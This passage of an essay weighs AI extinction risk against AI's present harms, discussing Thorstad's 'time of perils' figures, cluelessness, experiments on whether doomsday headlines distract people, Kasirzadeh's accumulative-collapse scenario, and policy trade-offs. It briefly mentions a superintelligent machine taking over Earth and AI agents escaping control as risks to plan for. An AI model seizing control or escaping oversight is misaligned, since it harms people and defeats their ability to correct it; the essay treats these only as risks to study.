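Reducing the risk can still be enormously valuable if humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. These are Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of human life, if the risk stays at 20% a century until the perils end:

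| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no sign that it will do so fast enough to cut the risk sharply. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but every country would prefer the others to pay. Colonies on Mars would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth.

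He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, for example by managing every other danger. That is a large gap when the risk comes from AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI is largely a step risk, so humanity may not face it again in every later century. Its author gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but called this a subjective judgement when a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%.

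Even a small chance of lasting safety has a large effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century for ever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16 ≈ 1.7 centuries

This is seventeen times the value in Thorstad's simplest model. The same reasoning applies to yearly rates. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which implies that humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should put the chance of surviving that long at about 18%.

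Thorstad's objection also weakens the case for the research in the £10 million example without overturning it. If the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century protects five centuries of human life, or about 50 billion lives, instead of 100 trillion. The research then saves about 218 lives on average instead of 436,000. That is still more than the 100 that the hospital checks save, but the decision is now close enough that a lower estimate of what the research achieves could reverse it.

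### Effects nobody can foresee

All these calculations assume that people can tell whether their actions make extinction less likely. Some critics think we have no idea what today's choices will do in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss this problem, known as "cluelessness", in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Part of their answer is to look for states that last once they begin, such as extinction. A planner therefore needs to know only whether a policy makes extinction less likely in the next few decades, not how people will live in the year 3000.

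It can be difficult to tell whether a project will reduce a distant risk. Thorstad points out that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because someone could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth. Deflection is obviously useful in Russell's example only because astronomers have already found an asteroid on its way. Similarly, AI safety research might make AI more reliable, and so encourage companies to build more powerful systems sooner.

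If the research in the example is exactly as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, its expected benefit is zero, no matter how many future people there are. If it has a 50.1% chance of helping and a 49.9% chance of doing equal harm, and 100 trillion lives are at stake, it saves about 4,400 lives on average. Longtermists can say that this slight advantage is enough, but critics can reply that nobody can tell 50.1% from 50%, and they seem right about that. It therefore makes sense to prefer projects whose early effects people can check, such as a method that measurably makes today's models more honest.

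The hospital checks also have unforeseeable effects, since the people they save will have descendants. Anyone who ignores those effects because they could just as easily be good as bad should also ignore the equally unclear effects of AI research.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Ng also objected that hype about evil AI was helping to hide the more serious problem of lost jobs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both.

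Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The third used all three ratings.

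The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction.

One result suggested that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so if a few headlines do distract people, the effect is probably small.

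But participants read the headlines only once, and they could give every danger a high rating, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. The experiments can't settle that argument, because participants didn't have to give up one concern for another.

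Campaigners who worry about extinction may do better by talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise public concern about AI more effectively than those about extinction.

### Disaster by accumulation

The two concerns compete much less if present harms could lead to the distant catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society over the years until it can no longer recover from a shock.

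Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system is powerful enough to cause all this, so the scenario doesn't require AGI.

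Suppose AI does one unit of damage to society each year, and society collapses if the total reaches 15. If institutions repair 10% of the existing damage every year, the total never rises above 10. If they repair only 5%, it reaches 15 after about 27 years. The yearly damage is the same in both cases, so survival depends on whether courts, regulators and the press keep their ability to repair it. Kasirzadeh expects society to become less able to correct itself as the harms build up.

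Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so Covid is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are permanent. Kasirzadeh also gives no probability for the scenario, and its weakest part is the step from widespread war to a collapse that humanity could never reverse.

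*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does today could make other threats to humanity worse. If AI leads a country's citizens to stop believing official warnings, for example, the country would handle a pandemic badly and might also fail to agree on a pause in AI development when one was needed. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more time such damage has to build up, so a long timeline is a reason to take present harms more seriously.

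### Dropping the labels

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two camps well before ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was the wrong focus. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that policies and partnerships formed around today's problems could strongly affect later ones, and that people working on today's problems could learn from long-range forecasting.

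Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and split the labels "near-term" and "long-term" into four separate questions:

- Is the research about today's AI or much more advanced AI?
- Is it about immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- How well do people understand the problem?
- How extreme could the harm be?

Today's AI could change what people expect to keep private, and that change could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases because they fit neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label.

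The four questions also help show what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Better labels won't settle that, but they might stop people from arguing about dates when they disagree about something else.

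### Where money and law have to choose

Some measures reduce both present harms and distant risks. If companies must report serious AI incidents, regulators can spot faulty medical software and learn early if AI agents are escaping control. Better security protects customers' data today and would make a superhuman system harder to steal later. *Bridging the gap* proposes that people focused on present harms and people focused on distant risks seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which they support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons.

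Such agreements work only if people's priorities aren't too far apart. Suppose a shared measure does 6 units of good against present harms and 5 against distant risks. For the same money, a specialised measure could do 10 units against present harms or 9 against distant risks. If someone counts a unit against distant risks as *w* units against present harms, the shared measure is the best choice when:

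6 + 5*w* > 10 and 6 + 5*w* > 9*w*

This is true if *w* is between 0.8 and 1.5. Anyone with a *w* above 1.5, such as a longtermist with a *w* of 100, would choose the specialised measure against distant risks.

Laws can also force a choice between reducing present harms and reducing distant risks. A rule that applies only to the largest AI models will miss a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it for bias, but nobody can recall the weights if the model proves dangerous. To catch someone designing a biological weapon, a company may have to monitor what all its users ask, and surveillance is one of the harms that Kasirzadeh fears will accumulate. Lawmakers could limit this conflict by allowing automatic checks for a short list of catastrophic uses and forbidding companies to keep or share anything else.

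Budgets are usually easier to divide than laws. If an agency has fifty inspectors and all of them work on present harms, moving five to distant risks will probably gain more than it loses, because those five can start with the most useful work that nobody is doing. For the same reason, an agency that works only on distant risks would probably gain by moving some inspectors to present harms. Someone who thinks AGI is probably fifty years away could reasonably move fewer than five to distant risks, but would need to be very confident about the date, or about how little early work can achieve, to move none.
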